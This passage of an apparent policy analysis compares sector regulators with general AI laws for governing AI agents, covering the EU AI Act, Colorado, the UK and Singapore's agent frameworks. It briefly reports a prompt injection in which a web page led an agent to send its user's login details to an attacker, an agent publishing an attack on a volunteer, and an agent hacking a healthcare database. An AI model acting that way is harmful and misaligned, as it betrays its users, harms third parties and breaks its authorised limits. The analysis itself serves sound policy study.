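The OCC was by far the fastest, but its framework isn't binding on banks. The Consumer Duty, which is binding on firms, took only five months less than Colorado's law, even though Colorado replaced its first version along the way. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but speed seems to depend at least as much on whether a text is binding as on whether a sector regulator writes it. Regulators also don't always act quickly when they can. The 2011 model guidance, for example, lasted 15 years.

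Guidance can lose its advantage if it has enough force to count as a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker. An agency must send such a rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can overturn it. Changing guidance also doesn't immediately change how examiners behave. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated expectations to AI, PYMNTS reported.

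A better argument is that broad sector duties, such as FINRA's supervision rule, rarely need revision, though they leave firms less certain about what they must do when they use an agent.

### The case for general law

Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the policy organisation The Future Society, want to fix the EU AI Act rather than leave agents to sector regulators. They concede that the Act "applies to agents in principle, but falls short in practice". They propose technical standards that explicitly cover agents, along with guidance from the EU's AI Office for developers of the most capable models.

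One reason to prefer general law is that agents fail in similar ways in many industries. In one incident Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page sent its user's login details to the attacker. The same trick could work on an agent at a bank, a clinic or a travel company. Some agents also cause harm outside any supervised sector, where no sector regulator has a reason to act. In February 2026, for example, an agent wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

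A law that covers every industry can be too vague to apply to any particular agent. The Act's accuracy requirement, for example, doesn't fit an agent that has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention when it allocates housing assistance. The Act also requires a stop button, but stopping an agent may not restore a safe state if it has already made a payment that nobody can undo. Legislators can leave such details to standards, as the EU did, but then companies have to wait for the standards.

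General law is also not always more complete than sector rules. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the Act's list of attacks includes data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection. According to industry summaries, Freddie Mac's mortgage rules do list prompt injection, so the company's contract may be more current on this point than the EU's statute.

Another reason for general law is that many developers are outside sector supervision. Sector regulators respond by holding the firm that uses the agent responsible. Under Singapore's new guidelines, financial institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This gives a bank a reason to choose its supplier carefully, but it is less efficient when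 the fault is in a model that hundreds of banks use. If 400 banks each spend 300 hours testing that model, they spend a total of 120,000 hours, and none of them can correct the fault. The developer could correct it once for all of them, although only the bank knows whether its own agent may refund a fee or close an account.

Responsibility also can't fall on a supervised user when an agent doesn't have one. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, told Banking Dive in June that customers might give their own agents standing orders to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. The bank would then face a run by agents it hadn't chosen, tested or configured.

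Banks accept part of this argument when it concerns their competitors. In a letter to the White House's science office, the Bank Policy Institute asked for "comparative parity for banks and nonbank innovators", according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Legislators could achieve parity through a general AI law, but they could also do so by relaxing the rules for banks.

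The argument from individual rights is that a refused applicant shouldn't need to know which agency regulates the company that refused her. General laws that predate AI already protect her to some extent. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used state consumer protection and fair lending laws to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. But those laws mostly help after somebody suspects discrimination, and a right to notice and an explanation can give an applicant reason to suspect it. General AI laws also don't apply uniformly. The EU's requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights, for instance, excludes most private employers.

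### What the EU's delay and Colorado's repeal show

Supporters of general law have to explain why the EU postponed its high-risk duties and why Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect. Both legislatures adopted duties before companies had the details they needed to comply, or before enough businesses accepted the duties. A general law also gives companies in every industry a reason to lobby against it.

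Sector regulators have also retreated. In 2025, the SEC withdrew its proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, the FHFA withdrew its bulletin on unfair practices, and CMS left specific AI rules out of its final Medicare rule. These reversals suggest that political resistance affects both ambitious sector rules and ambitious general laws. Late technical standards are more of a problem for general law, because a sector regulator can refer to practices its firms already know.

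The delay and the repeal don't show whether general laws protect people from badly controlled agents, because no company has yet had to follow the EU's high-risk duties or either of Colorado's laws when running a credit agent.

### Singapore's combination

The argument for a combination is that identifying agents and keeping records of what they do raise much the same problems in every sector, while the limits agents need vary by sector. A bank and a clinic both need to know whom an agent represents, but only the clinic needs a limit on the dose an agent may renew. A general AI law would be poorly suited to setting that limit.

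Singapore has gone furthest in putting a general framework for AI agents alongside financial rules. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees digital technology, wrote the framework. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, is responsible for the financial rules.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, January 2026 | Any organisation that deploys agents | Voluntary |
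| MAS's Guidelines on AI Risk Management, October 2026 | All financial institutions | Supervisory expectations, which apply in two stages in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), July 2026 | Financial firms that use agents | White paper by MAS and industry |
| "Know your agent" protocol | Financial institutions and customers' agents | Announced in November 2026 and still in development |

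None of these texts is law. Departing from MAS's guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may take it into account when judging how risky a firm is. The guidelines cover every form of AI, and MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need on agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). On the day MAS issued the guidelines, a minister told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

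MAS's plans deal with delegated authority more directly than the EU AI Act or Colorado's law does. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said in November that a bank can't currently tell whether a customer's agent has her full authorisation or is staying within her instructions. "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" he asked (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Under the planned protocol, the bank would learn the agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and how reliable it is. The bank could then set its own terms and give the agent a separate, secure channel.

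SAFR adds checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Suppose a company tells its agent to pay only approved suppliers, and the agent proposes to pay a new one. The checkpoint compares the proposal with the company's instruction, records the mismatch and blocks the payment. An investigator would later have a record, kept outside the agent, of what it tried to do. The checkpoint would still allow a payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, because the instruction permits it.

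Firms have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients, according to *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. These trials show that firms can use the framework, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents losses, because the industry that tested it also helped to develop it.

MAS is also setting up a sandbox for agents that use digital money. Companies will set their agents' mandates, and participating banks will set the controls and decide which instructions to accept. Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, favours strict limits of this kind. He asks why firms would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

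Critics could object that two layers of rules mean two sets of paperwork. Legislators can reduce the duplication by dividing the subjects between the layers, so that a bank shows an agent's identity once, in a common format, and reports the agent's payment limits only to the bank's own supervisor.

Developers whom no sector regulator supervises are harder to bind. The Singaporean protocol could partly solve this, because banks could refuse agents that don't use it. A developer that wants access to bank accounts would then have a commercial reason to comply, even if MAS had no legal power over it. This works only if banks can recognise agents. A customer who gives an agent her password bypasses this check, which is one reason Chia told consumers not to.

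The protocol is also a financial one. If health authorities designed a different protocol, an agent that arranged and paid for a knee operation would need two identities and might keep two unconnected records. IMDA seems the obvious body to prevent this, and it has already commented on agents in its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB. But while its framework is voluntary, it can't require hospitals and banks to use the same format.

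### The UK without a general AI statute

The British government chose in 2023 not to pass a general AI law. In a white paper, it set out five principles, including fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them. The government argued that "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. The next government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but the UK still has no general AI statute.

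The UK governs agents through some general laws as well as through sector regulators. Under data protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025, a person can contest a significant decision that software made without meaningful human involvement, and can have a human intervene. This right applies whether the decision came from a bank, a shop or a landlord. It doesn't apply if a British loan officer properly considers an agent's recommendation before refusing a loan, whereas Colorado's law can still apply if the recommendation materially influenced the officer.

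So the UK already has some of the protections for individuals that supporters of general law want, but far fewer of the requirements they want for developers. If a supplier refuses to give a British bank its agent's test results or logs, the FCA may have no power over the supplier. Singapore's current approach has the same weakness. Singapore has more texts than the UK, but the two countries differ less in legal force than this suggests.

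### What evidence separates the positions

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Supporters of sector rules believe that harm depends mostly on how a firm uses an agent, while supporters of general law put more weight on how the developer built it. The experiments on teams of Claude agents support the case for sector rules, since the models that behaved worst on one task were not always the worst on another. Prompt injection supports the case for general law, because agents are vulnerable to it before any firm decides how to use them.

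They also disagree about whether a firm can control an agent it buys. Banks' lack of kill switches is a bad sign, but the banks may have been unable to install them or may not have tried. A regulator could find out by asking each bank to suspend a purchased agent during an examination and timing how long it takes.

Enforcement cases are little help so far. No regulator appears to have penalised a firm because its agent exceeded the authority somebody gave it. The closest cases concern other problems:

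- The US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI in August 2025, alleging that it misled small businesses about what they could earn with its AI sales tools. The case concerns the company's claims about its product.
- Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed, but Amazon had not. This is a private dispute, and Amazon relied on computer misuse law.
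- An OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database in 2026, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. An Australian inquiry called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but an inquiry is not an enforcement action.

Very few financial firms let agents act with little human involvement, so agents have had few opportunities to exceed their authority. Regulators may also record an agent's mistake as an ordinary payment error. The absence of cases therefore doesn't show that agents stay within their authority.

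Research comparing the two designs is thin as well. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) compares the EU's draft AI Act with China's rules for particular uses of algorithms and finds elements of both designs in each system. For example, China built a registry of algorithms that it could reuse in later rules. The comparison predates today's agents, and China's rules target applications such as recommendation systems rather than industries. Like the European Banking Authority's mapping of the AI Act, the paper compares legal rules and does not measure whether either design reduces harm.

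Colorado could soon provide better evidence. From January, banks and online shops that offer credit will have to give refused applicants many of the same explanations and reviews, but bank examiners will supervise only the banks. If human reviewers reversed 10% of agents' refusals at banks and 25% at shops, that would be some evidence that supervision improves agents' decisions, although the banks and shops would also have different applicants and loans. Researchers would need the companies' figures, and the statute does not appear to require companies to publish them.
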